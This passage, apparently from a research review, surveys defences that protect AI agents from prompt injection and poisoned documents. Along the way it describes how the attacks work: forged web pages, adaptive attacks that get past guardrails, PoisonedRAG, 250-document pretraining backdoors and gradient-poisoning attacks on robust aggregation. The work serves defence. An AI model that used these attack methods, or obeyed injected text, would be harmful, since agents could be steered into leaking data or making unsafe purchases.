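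This method uses influence more safely than a guardrail does. The trusted answer comes from a run that never read the untrusted documents, so mismeasuring influence can make that answer worse but cannot let hostile text into it. An attacker can still change the first answer enough to make the comparison fail, which leaves the output with its untrusted label. The method also can't help when the agent needs the untrusted page, for example because no trusted source mentions the recall. Like TMA-NM, it depends on correct labels, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that Fides, as deployed, treats an item as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

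*APEX* (October 2026) addresses the Alice problem more directly. Its system turns the user's request into a contract before the agent reads any outside text. The contract lists the permitted actions and the allowed sources for each detail. For the payment, it could require that the recipient is Alice and that the account number comes from her entry in the bank's records. The lookup can then fully determine the account number but cannot change who gets paid. The system also plants decoy values in outside text where no legitimate step would pick them up, and rejects any action that contains one.

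Attacks never succeeded on five of the six benchmarks in the paper, and succeeded 0.56% of the time on the sixth. The contract can't stop an attacker who controls content the user has authorised the agent to use. For example, if the user asks the agent to answer an email using the facts in its thread, and the attacker wrote the thread, a misleading reply satisfies the contract.

### One bit can decide a payment

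A stricter design reduces outside text to a number or a yes-or-no answer. A quarantined model reads the pages and answers the question "Has the recall ended?", and the part of the system that can buy things receives only that answer. An injected instruction to send out card details can't reach the tools, because it can at most flip the answer.

The computer scientists Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider proposed a way to measure what remains in *Quantification of Integrity* (2010). They call it contamination, the flow of information from untrusted inputs to trusted outputs:

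contamination = I(untrusted input ; trusted output | trusted input)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which here is the average number of bits that the untrusted input reveals about the output to someone who already knows the trusted input. A channel with N possible messages can carry at most log₂ N bits.

| What the outside text may pass on | Possible messages | Most contamination |
|---|---|---|
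| A yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A price from $0.00 to $999.99 | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| An eight-digit account number | 100 million | 26.6 bits |

The size of an input's influence doesn't determine how much harm it does. By this measure, Alice's account number contaminates the payment far more than a forged "yes" contaminates the heater purchase. But the account number only helps the agent do what the user wants, while the forged "yes", a single bit, decides whether the agent buys a dangerous heater.

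The average contamination can be much less than one bit. If pages lead to the answer "yes" 1% of the time and "no" otherwise, the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average. But in the rare case where an attacker forges the "yes", that answer still determines whether the agent makes the purchase. A limit on average contamination could therefore fail to stop this attack.

Narrow channels are still useful because they let a designer work out the worst possible outcome. If outside text can supply only a price, and the code accepts only prices from $5 to $50, a false price can cost the user at most $45 per purchase. If it can supply only a yes or no, the designer can decide what a "yes" can trigger. An answer that prompts another search needs little protection, but one that releases a payment might need the user's confirmation. The number of questions also matters, because 27 yes-or-no answers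 can specify any eight-digit account number if the system lets them select one.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most results so far come from attacks that predate the defence. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, observes what it blocks and tries again. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study that tested adaptive attackers against twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Those defences were mainly designed to recognise hostile text or to train the model to resist it.

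Guardrails that check actions have done better, but their results vary. In the AttriGuard tests, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Defence | Success rate of standard attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 5% | 52% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 30% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% |

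PromptArmor uses a language model to delete injected instructions. Like AttriGuard, MELON runs the agent a second time, but it masks the user's request instead of weakening the outside text. MELON's failure shows that a second run alone does not protect the agent. AttriGuard's attack success rate was 10% on Llama 3.3 70B, and it stayed at 7% on Gemini when the attacker had 500 attempts.

Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The hostile text only had to mention that more information was available there. It contained no command for the rewriting to weaken, and visiting the site looked like a reasonable part of the user's task. For that reason, He and colleagues do not regard the visits as mistakes in attribution, but the agent still went to the site the attacker chose.

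AgentSentry has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues tested it against 19 adapted attacks that worked on an undefended agent, and it stopped 17. The two that got through presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. These guardrails look for text that controls the agent, so poisoned evidence can get past them.

Defences that enforce fixed permissions have faced fewer adaptive tests. Narisetty and colleagues used the small model Qwen2.5-7B to test Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to fool the model that writes its rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. The lower figure may reflect a weak attack, since disguising the instruction as harmless probably also made the agent less likely to follow it. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%. *APEX*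 reports no successes in three kinds of adaptive attack.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

A proof could also cover attacks that nobody has tried, but it needs a definition of security that a useful agent can meet. The classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on the user's secrets. A calendar assistant whose job is to tell people when its user is free would fail this requirement.

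*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes comparing the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safety checks, but whose model never obeys outside text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leak that the reference agent lacks. More exactly, if an injection lets an attacker tell two possible values of the user's data apart, some input to the reference agent must also let the attacker tell them apart.

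Suppose the user has authorised the assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker's email says "send your calendar", and the assistant obeys. This doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the email also asks for a password reset code and the assistant sends it, the assistant is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent do that. The email had a decisive influence in both cases, but under this definition the assistant is insecure only if the injection gains the attacker something that the task did not already give away.

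The reference agent resembles the ideal behind AttriGuard, an agent that learns from outside text without following instructions in it. AttriGuard has to approximate such an agent by rewriting text, whereas Dongol defines it mathematically and reasons about every text an attacker might write. The main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that takes tools away from the agent. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the system removes every tool that an injection could call and never gives those tools back, then every plan is relatively secure. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the user's secrets, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Dongol checked the proof by computer.

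If a fence stops the agent from sending messages only after it has read a hostile email and then a secret, the injected instruction can act before the fence takes effect. Approval by the user can replace a fence, but if the user approves only "sending a message", an injected instruction can use that approval to send something else. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can see when messages are sent may still learn a little from the timing.

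Before opening the first page in the heater task, a fenced agent would have to give up the ability to buy anything. The definition doesn't count this loss, because the reference agent works behind the same fence and a system that blocks every action counts as perfectly secure. The definition also covers only leaks, so it would apply to the stolen card details but not to the purchase of a recalled heater, which need not reveal any secret. And it requires a plan made before the agent reads untrusted text, so it doesn't apply to agents that choose each step as they go.

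## What happens when the attacker sends many small inputs instead of one?

A cap on each document sets a price per document. If no page can move the agent's log-odds by more than a fixed amount, an attacker can still produce almost any belief by paying for enough pages:

number of pages = required change in log-odds / cap per page

In the heater example, the agent starts at 10% that the recall is over, and the cap is ln 3. Two forged pages can raise this to 50%, three to 75% and seven to more than 99%. A claim that starts at one in a million needs thirteen pages to pass 50%. Chang, Bao and colleagues could spend as little as $0.21 to optimise a text for retrieval, so thirteen pages might cost less than $3. Halving the cap would double the attacker's cost, but honest authors would also need twice as many pages to convince the agent.

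### Two documents, one author

Suppose again that 1% of authors are hostile, that hostile authors always make a certain claim, and that honest authors make it exactly when it is true. One document then multiplies the odds for the claim by at most 1/e, or 100. If two documents make the claim and it is false, both authors must be hostile, so

likelihood ratio = 1 / P(both authors are hostile)

If two independent authors wrote the documents, that probability is e² and the ratio is 10,000. If one person wrote both, the probability is e and the ratio stays at 100. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the claim's probability rises to 91% with two independent authors and 9% with one.

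Usually the agent doesn't know which case it is in. Let s be the probability that one person wrote all k documents, and suppose that otherwise the authors are independent. Then

P(all authors are hostile) = s × e + (1 − s) × e^k

The table keeps e at 1% and the prior odds at 1 to 1,000.

| Chance of a single author (s) | Ratio for two documents | Resulting probability | Ratio for ten documents | Resulting probability |
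|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 91% | 10^20 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 5,025 | 83% | 10,000 | 91% |
| 10% | 917 | 48% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100% | 100 | 9% | 100 | 9% |

The ratio can't exceed 1/(s × e), however many documents agree. If there is a 10% chance that one author wrote all the pages, eight more pages raise the claim's probability only from 48% to 50%. The same reasoning applies to honest copying. If nine shops take their recall information from one supplier's feed, an error in the feed appears on all nine sites.

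The cap should therefore apply to each source, so that all of its documents share one allowance. An attacker then gains nothing by publishing more pages under the same name, but can still pose as several sources.

### Telling sources apart

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studies this problem in networks of computers that know one another only through messages. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent participants. Without a trusted authority, a computer can test whether others are distinct only by giving them work that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving many puzzles at once. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants. If the tests happen at different times, one machine can take them in turn and create any number of identities.

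Allowing accepted participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs five participants to vouch for it, an attacker with five accepted identities can admit as many more as they like. Even one weak machine can get 200 identities accepted by a network of 1,000 honest participants if they test newcomers at different times, because it can show a different identity to each group of five. Douceur concludes that large networks can prevent the attack only if some authority certifies identities.

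The authority may be easy to overlook. Douceur describes a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, unrelated to the storage system, would have weakened the system's ability to tell machines apart. Similarly, an agent that treats each domain name as a separate source relies on the companies that sell domain names, which will sell hundreds to one customer. A domain restricted to government bodies is much better evidence of a distinct source.

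Later researchers found no general way around this. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it. Bazzi and Konjevod suggest the easier goal of testing for distinctness within a group instead of between every two members. This could be enough for a cap. If an agent knew that ten pages came from at least four authors, it could allow them four authors' worth of influence without knowing who wrote which page.

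### How few documents an attacker needs

In many systems, an attacker needs only a handful of false documents to change the answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The system fetched five texts for each question, and the language model, PaLM 2, gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. Each false text began with the question, which made it rank highly in the search, and continued with a false passage. Texts containing only the question succeeded 3% of the time, and texts containing only the false passage succeeded 69% of the time.

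The five texts made up less than 0.0002% of the collection but about 96% of what the model read. Giving each passage one vote would not have stopped this attack, because the attacker held nearly all the votes. Allowing only one passage per source would have left the attacker with one vote in five, unless the five texts appeared to come from different sources. The attack succeeded less often when the system fetched more than five texts, because the attacker had not written the extra ones.

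Newer attacks need only one document per question. Besides AuthChain, they include *ToxicRAG* (2026) and the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The last one plants text that calls the correct answer outdated and says the latest data confirm the false one, which gives the model a reason to dismiss all the honest passages beside it. A system like RobustRAG should resist this because it processes each passage separately.

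Some evidence suggests that a larger collection helps. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of PoisonedRAG in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. But Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded in a collection of millions of documents, so size alone is not a reliable defence. Legitimate documents dilute the attack only if they rank above the false ones in the search results.

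An attacker can also plant documents in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the trigger followed by gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger.

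The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share. This is probably because the trigger never appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to contradict the planted association. An agent faces a similar problem when it researches an obscure claim that no honest page contradicts. Differential privacy gives little protection against this many documents, since even at ε = 0.1 its guarantee allows 250 records to multiply the probability of an output by up to 72 billion.

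The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack. Anthropic describes it as a result about simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. It survived clean post-training and worked more often in larger models, up to the 4 billion parameters they tested. But in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, it worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted at an earlier stage of post-training.

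The share of poisoned training data does affect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage to predictions on clean text grows roughly as a power of that share.

### Small pushes that add up

Researchers have studied repeated small attacks most closely in distributed training, where many computers (workers) train one model together. In each round, every worker uses its own data to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change the model. A central server averages the gradients and updates the model. One hostile worker can shift the average by any amount, so robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits each worker's effect.

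The trimmed mean sorts the workers' values for each coordinate, drops the largest and smallest few, and averages the rest. Krum instead uses one worker's whole gradient. With n workers, up to m of them hostile, it adds up each gradient's squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the gradient with the smallest total. Both rules keep a hostile worker from skewing the result by sending an enormous gradient.

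Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, got past both by keeping the hostile values within the normal spread. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are hostile and all report the same value, somewhat above the honest mean. If at least two of the 26 honest workers report higher values, a majority of the values are at or above the attacker's, and the median is the attacker's value. The attacker therefore picks a value that two honest workers are likely to exceed. On a normal distribution, this is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, because about 8% of values lie beyond that point, or about two workers in 26.

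Krum fails because honest gradients are far apart when there are many dimensions. If each of d coordinates has a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2d. If a hostile gradient is z standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate, its squared distance from an honest one is about (1 + z²)d. When z is below 1, the hostile gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another, so Krum tends to choose it.

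These small errors add up because they all point the same way. If honest noise has a standard deviation of 1 per round and the attacker adds a bias of 0.1, then after 100 rounds the total noise and the total bias are both about 10. After 10,000 rounds, the noise is about 100 and the bias is 1,000. In Baruch and colleagues' tests, corrupting 20% of the workers cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. The attacker could also plant backdoors without reducing accuracy.

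Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule can prevent this if it ignores which worker sent which gradient in earlier rounds. Even after unlimited training, the remaining error can be at least on the order of

δσ² / μ

where δ is the share of hostile workers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. In a single round, a small hostile push looks just like ordinary noise. The server can detect it only by noticing that the same workers push in the same direction every time.

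Their defence uses momentum to provide that memory. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients:

new average = (1 − β) × new gradient + β × old average

With β at 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 gradients, and its noise is only about 7% of the noise in one gradient. A constant push of half a single gradient's standard deviation, too small to detect in one gradient, shifts the average by about seven of its own standard deviations. A hostile worker can reduce its push to fit the narrower spread, but it then does much less damage.

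The server combines these averages by centred clipping, a version of Huber's clipped residuals for many dimensions. It starts from the previous round's result, v, and calculates

new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / |xᵢ − v|)

where xᵢ is the average from worker i. No worker can move the result by more than τ/n in one step. In tests with 25 workers, usually including 5 hostile ones, momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centred clipping did best in nearly all cases. The proof covers at most 10% hostile workers.

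Karimireddy and colleagues also found that median-like rules and Krum could fail even without an attacker. They used handwritten digits, with each digit half as common as the one before. Models trained with these rules learned only the two most common digits and reached 75% accuracy, because the rules treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers. Centred clipping did not have this problem.

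Memory helps only if the hostile workers keep the same identities. If different workers can be hostile in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, but people who publish web pages do not register with an agent. An agent could still keep a running total of how far each source has moved each belief, similar to the cumulative check in EB-MAS. An attacker who used a new domain for every claim would start from zero each time, so the starting allowance for an unknown source has to be small.

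### Influence that a source has to earn

A small starting allowance would make honest newcomers almost useless unless they could increase it. In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the Influence Limiter, an algorithm that lets newcomers increase their allowance by being right. They designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict whether a user will like an item. They summarise it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

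The system keeps a balance for each rater. A new rater starts with c/n, where n is the number of false identities the system must withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept. When someone rates an item, the system moves its prediction towards the one the rating suggests, but only as far as the rater's balance could cover the added error if the rating were wrong. After the user tries the item and reports whether they liked it, the system adds to the rater's balance any error the move removed, or subtracts any error it added.

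For example, suppose the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, c is 1 and n is 1,000. A new rater's balance is then 0.001. The system predicts a 50% chance that the user will like an item, so its error will be 0.25 either way. If the rater says the user will like it, the system can raise the prediction only to 50.1%. At that prediction, the error would be 0.251 if the rater is wrong, and the extra 0.001 would use up the rater's balance. If the rater is right, the error falls by almost 0.001 and the balance nearly doubles. The table shows what happens to a rater who is always right about items whose predictions start at 50%.

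| Rating | Balance before it | Prediction can rise from 50% to |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.001 | 50.1% |
| 5th | 0.016 | 51.6% |
| 8th | 0.114 | 60.3% |
| 10th | 0.352 | 77.6% |
| 12th | 0.790 | 100% |

Each identity can do at most c/n of net damage, so n identities can do at most c in total. In the example, 1,000 false identities can add at most 1 to the total error. Turning a 50% prediction into complete confidence in the wrong answer adds 0.75, so the limit allows this once but not twice.

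To withstand a million false identities instead of a thousand, the system has to start each rater at 0.000001. An honest rater then needs about ten more correct ratings to reach full influence, because each one roughly doubles the rater's balance at first. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), and that any system with the same protection must lose about this much in the worst case. The loss is unavoidable because it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser. If attackers can create unlimited identities, a robust system has to ignore everyone, so an agent that reads the open web also needs a way to make new identities scarce or expensive.

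The Influence Limiter also handles copying without having to detect it. If one source has already moved the prediction to the right answer, a later source that repeats the claim barely changes the prediction and adds almost nothing to its own balance. A hundred copies of an accurate news site would therefore not build up large balances, as long as the original reached the agent first.

However, the method depends on finding out which sources were right. A recommender system gets this information when its user rates the item. An agent might get it by checking the regulator's database a week later, but for many claims it will never get a clear answer, and sources that report only such claims can't earn influence.

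*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* extends the idea to a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious member. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than their number of interactions, so the loss per interaction falls over time. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes.

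### Markets in which wealth sets influence

Resnick and Sami compare their method to a prediction market, where people trade on whether something will happen and profit if they move the price towards the truth. In a simple betting pool, people with more money have more influence. Suppose each person divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their beliefs, and the winning side shares the whole pool. The share of money on "yes" is then the average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by wealth.

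Suppose an informed person has $90 and gives the claim a probability of 80%, while an attacker has $10 and bets as if the probability were 10%. The pool's estimate is 73%. If the claim is true, the informed person ends up with $98.63 and the attacker with $1.37, so the attacker has much less influence on the next question. Dividing the $10 among a thousand accounts would not have changed the estimate, so false identities alone don't help the attacker.

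But an attacker can bring in money from elsewhere. An attacker with $810 instead of $10 could pull the estimate down to 17%. This would be expensive if the claim were true, but it might be worthwhile if the false estimate led to a larger profit outside the pool. In the Influence Limiter, a source can't buy a balance directly and has to earn anything beyond c/n by improving predictions.

### A source that behaves well until it matters

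A source can also earn influence in order to misuse it. Suppose a website reports thermostat prices accurately until its balance reaches 0.79, then publishes a forged notice that the heater recall is over. That notice alone can now move the agent from 50% to complete certainty. The bound still holds, because the notice adds at most c/n more error than the price reports removed. But the price reports may have saved the user a few cents each, while the notice leads the agent to buy a dangerous heater.

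One remedy is to measure error by its cost to the user. If a hundred correct price reports each save 50 cents, the site earns a balance of $50, which is too little to cover a false claim that might cost the user $2,000. An attacker would then have to provide about as much value as they hoped to steal. But honest sources would rarely earn enough to influence a large decision, and it is hard to put a dollar value on harms such as a house fire. Keeping separate balances for prices and safety notices would also help, but sources would have to prove themselves again on every subject, which would be slow for safety notices because few recalls end in any given year.

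The Influence Limiter also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker could use a rating to distort later predictions, especially if the attacker knows the algorithm. An agent has the same problem if a harmless-looking page affects which pages the agent opens next.

Attackers can also buy influence that others have earned. Resnick and Sami mention a side market in which people paid users of the news site Digg to vote for their articles. Similarly, someone might buy a product-review site with ten years of accurate reports and publish the forged notice there. Unless the agent learned of the sale, it would give the new owner all the influence the previous owner had earned.

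## What does slower updating cost when the surprising document is true?

An agent that lets each document multiply the odds for a claim by at most 10 needs six independent documents to go from odds of 1 to 1,000 to odds of 1,000 to 1. With a cap of 2 it needs twenty. The odds have to grow by a factor of one million, so

number of documents = ln(1,000,000) / ln(cap), rounded up

Suppose a regulator extends the heater recall to a new model, and one independent report of it appears each week. The agent reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 that the extension is real after six weeks with the cap of 10, and after twenty weeks with the cap of 2. Without a cap, the regulator's notice alone could bring the agent to those odds on the first day.

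Honest authors need as many documents as an attacker does to change an agent's belief, but they often have fewer. An attacker can write twenty pages in an afternoon, while a recall notice or a warning about a security flaw may exist only once. Press coverage helps little if all documents from one origin share an allowance, because thirty news stories that repeat the notice count as one source. This rule makes repetition useless to an attacker, but it also slows the agent's acceptance of true news from a single origin. False beliefs last longer too, because a document that corrects one is surprising to the agent.

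### The price on clean data

Statisticians measure the price of a robust method by its efficiency, the share of the data that the ordinary mean would need to be equally precise when nothing is wrong with the data. On normal data the median's efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 100 observations is about as precise as the mean of 64. Huber's estimator does much better. With σ, the standard deviation, set to 1, its efficiency is

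P² / E[ψ²]

where P is the share of observations that it leaves unclipped and E[ψ²] is the average squared residual after clipping. The table gives this figure for several clipping points k, along with the share of bad data for which each k is the best choice.

| Clipping point k | Share of bad data it suits | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 1% | 99% |
| 1.345 | 6% | 95% |
| 1.14 | 10% | 92% |
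| 0.55 | 40% | 81% |

Protecting against 10% bad data is therefore equivalent to losing about 8% of the sample. For tests between two hypotheses, Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that a robust test needs at most a constant multiple of the data an ordinary test needs, provided contamination is low enough compared with how easily the two uncontaminated distributions can be told apart.

That constant can still be large when a few observations provide most of the evidence, as in the recall example. When the recall has ended, 30% of honest pages carry the notice (likelihood ratio 30) and the other 70% don't (likelihood ratio 0.71). The next table shows how much evidence for the truth an honest page adds on average in this case, and how many pages it takes at that rate to move the odds from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1.

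| Treatment of each page | Average evidence per page, in nats | Pages needed |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 0.78 | 18 |
| Huber's limits for 5% hostile pages (0.76 and 4.8) | 0.28 | 50 |
| Fixed cap of 3 | 0.09 | 159 |
| Fixed cap of 2 | −0.03 | never |

With the cap of 2, reading honest pages moves the agent away from the truth. Each notice can only double the odds, and the cap doesn't weaken the evidence from pages without a notice, which are numerous enough to outweigh it. Any cap below about 2.25 has this effect here. Huber's limits avoid it because they come from a model of the hostile pages, which also weakens the evidence from pages without a notice, so that each multiplies the odds by 0.76 instead of 0.71. A designer who picks a cap by intuition and applies it only to strong evidence could build an agent that grows more confident in a falsehood as it reads more honest pages.

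### How long a real change goes unnoticed

Many surprising documents report that something has changed, and a branch of statistics called change detection studies how quickly a monitor can notice. A standard method, CUSUM, adds up the log-likelihood ratios of "changed" against "unchanged", resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per observation after the change, so anything that lowers that average lengthens the delay.

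Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn applied Huber's clipping to CUSUM in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009). They proved that, when false alarms are rare, clipping multiplies the delay by at most the average evidence without clipping divided by the average evidence with it. In the recall example, that limit is 0.78/0.28, or about 2.8.

They also simulated a monitor watching normal data whose mean rises by one standard deviation, with one false alarm allowed per 1,000 observations. On clean data, a test with clipping for 5% contamination needed 15.1 observations to detect the change. The best unclipped test needed 9.1 in one table and about 10.5 in two others that cover the same case, so clipping lengthened the delay by between 44% and 66%, depending on the table. With clipping for 0.5% contamination, the delay was 11.3 observations, compared with 10.4 without clipping.

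A second simulation suggests that caution adds the most delay, relative to the fastest possible test, when the change is large. The monitor didn't know the size of the rise, and Unnikrishnan and colleagues designed the test for the smallest rise they considered, a tenth of a standard deviation. The test was as fast as possible for that rise, but it took 21.5 observations, about twice the minimum, for a rise ten times larger. A rival test that estimates the size of the rise as observations arrive took only 12.4 for the larger rise, but took about twice as long as the first test for the smallest one.

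Better algorithms can't remove all of the delay. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) proves lower bounds that apply to every method when some of the data are bad. It also gives a procedure, built from the median and a robust mean, that comes within logarithmic factors of those bounds.

### Is a capped belief incoherent?

The average of the beliefs that a Bayesian expects to hold after seeing new evidence must equal the present belief, so a reasoner who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) applies it to medicine, where a patient's estimated risk has no systematic tendency to drift further in the same direction once a doctor has taken a test result into account.

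The heater example shows how a cap can break this rule. Before opening a page, the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the recall is over. It can calculate how likely the page is to contain the notice, what it would believe in either case, and the average of those two beliefs.

| How the agent updates | Chance of a notice | Belief after a notice | Belief after no notice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
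| Treats every page as honest | 3.9% | 77% | 7.3% | 10% |
| The same, with a fixed cap of 3 | 3.9% | 25% | 7.3% | 8% |
| Allows for 5% hostile pages, half with the notice | 6.2% | 50% | 7.4% | 10% |

The agent with the fixed cap knows before reading the page that it will, on average, lower its belief. After the agent reads a notice, the error is in the opposite direction, because its belief is 25% while its own likelihoods imply 77%. If it plans to check the regulator's database tomorrow, and the cap doesn't apply there, it expects its belief to average 77% then. Suppose someone offers it 25 cents today for a ticket that pays $1 if the recall is over. The price is fair according to its stored belief, but its own likelihoods imply that it would lose an average of 52 cents by selling.

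The agent in the last row breaks no rule, although it also responds to the notice much less than a trusting reader would. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, prove a general version of this. They list conditions that together characterise Bayes' rule for a reasoner who believes the stated likelihoods, and then drop one of them, Homogeneity. Under Homogeneity only the ratios between likelihoods matter, so a signal that is a hundred times rarer under every hypothesis has the same effect. They show that a reasoner who meets all the other conditions must update by

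new belief ∝ old belief × [τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × ρ]

where τ is the reasoner's trust in the stated likelihood and ρ is the likelihood if that account of the source is wrong. This is still Bayes' rule, applied to a source that might not be what it seems. With τ = 1 − e, it has the same form as the earlier formula for a source that may be hostile.

In their example, a work acquaintance emails to ask for money, and the rarity of such requests suggests a scam. The same applies to the recall notice. If honest sites carry it 30% of the time when a recall has ended and 1% when it has not, the reader in the last row of the table uses a likelihood ratio of 9. If the figures are 0.3% and 0.01%, the face-value ratio is still 30, but the reader should use only 1.1, because nearly all such notices now come from hostile pages.

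A fixed cap depends only on the face-value ratio, so it satisfies Homogeneity and treats the two notices alike. Noor and Yang's first theorem implies that it must break one of their other conditions. (The theorem assumes at least four possible states of the world, but the table shows a failure with two.) The reply to the objection therefore works for a cap that follows from doubt about the source, but not for one that a designer simply imposes. Huber's limits are coherent if the agent believes the worst-case distributions behind them, since it then applies Bayes' rule to those distributions.

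Coherence is a weak requirement, though. An agent that gave every source, including the regulator, a 60% chance of being hostile could satisfy the martingale property and still learn almost nothing.

### Do language models update correctly without a cap?

The harm a cap does also depends on how the model would have updated without one. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measured violations of the martingale property in six models from 2024 and 2025. They had a second model rate how strongly each answer favoured a claim at successive steps of reasoning, and calculated the slope of the change in belief against the starting belief. A Bayesian's slope is zero. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts ten percentage points higher tends to move a further point upwards.

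When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, averaging 0.04 on forecasting questions and 0.10 on disputed opinions. Their reasoning mostly strengthened what they already believed, which a cap on outside evidence would not correct. But the study is more about a model's own reasoning than its response to new documents.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a newer study where evidence does arrive, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. They had five frontier models choose laboratory experiments in rounds and see the results after each round. On average the models overreacted to new data in every version of the task, most of all in the first round. They also corrected a flaw in the slope measure. Noise in the measured beliefs pushes the slope down, which makes even a perfect Bayesian seem to overreact,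 so this flaw can't explain the positive slopes that He, Shirado and colleagues found.

If agents overreact to web pages as these models did to experimental results, some slowing would bring them closer to Bayes' rule. But a fixed cap may slow the wrong updates, because it shrinks the response to strong evidence and leaves the response to weak evidence unchanged. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Akke and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models also overreacted to weak signals. Tempering would reduce the response to both weak and strong evidence, but an attacker can overcome it with a more extreme document.

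### Information that any protection must discard

The Influence Limiter discards some of the information honest raters provide while they are earning influence. Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case, and that this loss grows with log(n/c). Their upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor, so a somewhat better algorithm might exist, but it could not avoid the loss.

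Because of the logarithm, extra protection discards fairly little additional information. When c is 1, protecting against a million false identities discards only twice as much information as protecting against a thousand. The bound also covers everything a rater ever contributes, so an honest source loses a limited total amount of information and can then have full influence. Resnick and Sami contrast this with a static limit on each participant, which discards more of what honest participants know because it never relaxes.

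The agent loses information from a source before that source has earned influence. An engineer who posts one warning about a faulty thermostat has earned none, unlike a site that has published a thousand accurate prices. The theorem limits how much information the agent loses from that engineer, but the lost information may be the only warning that existed.

### What defences cost when nobody attacks

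Most of what an agent reads is honest, so even slight harm from a defence on each item could matter more than a rare attack. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this harm for four defences against memory poisoning. The agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the first 150 messages of each of five long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark and saved memories. It then answered 255 questions, 55 of which had no answer in the conversation. None of the messages was hostile. Bhowmik ran each condition three times, changing only the defence between conditions.

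The accuracy column covers the 200 questions that had an answer.

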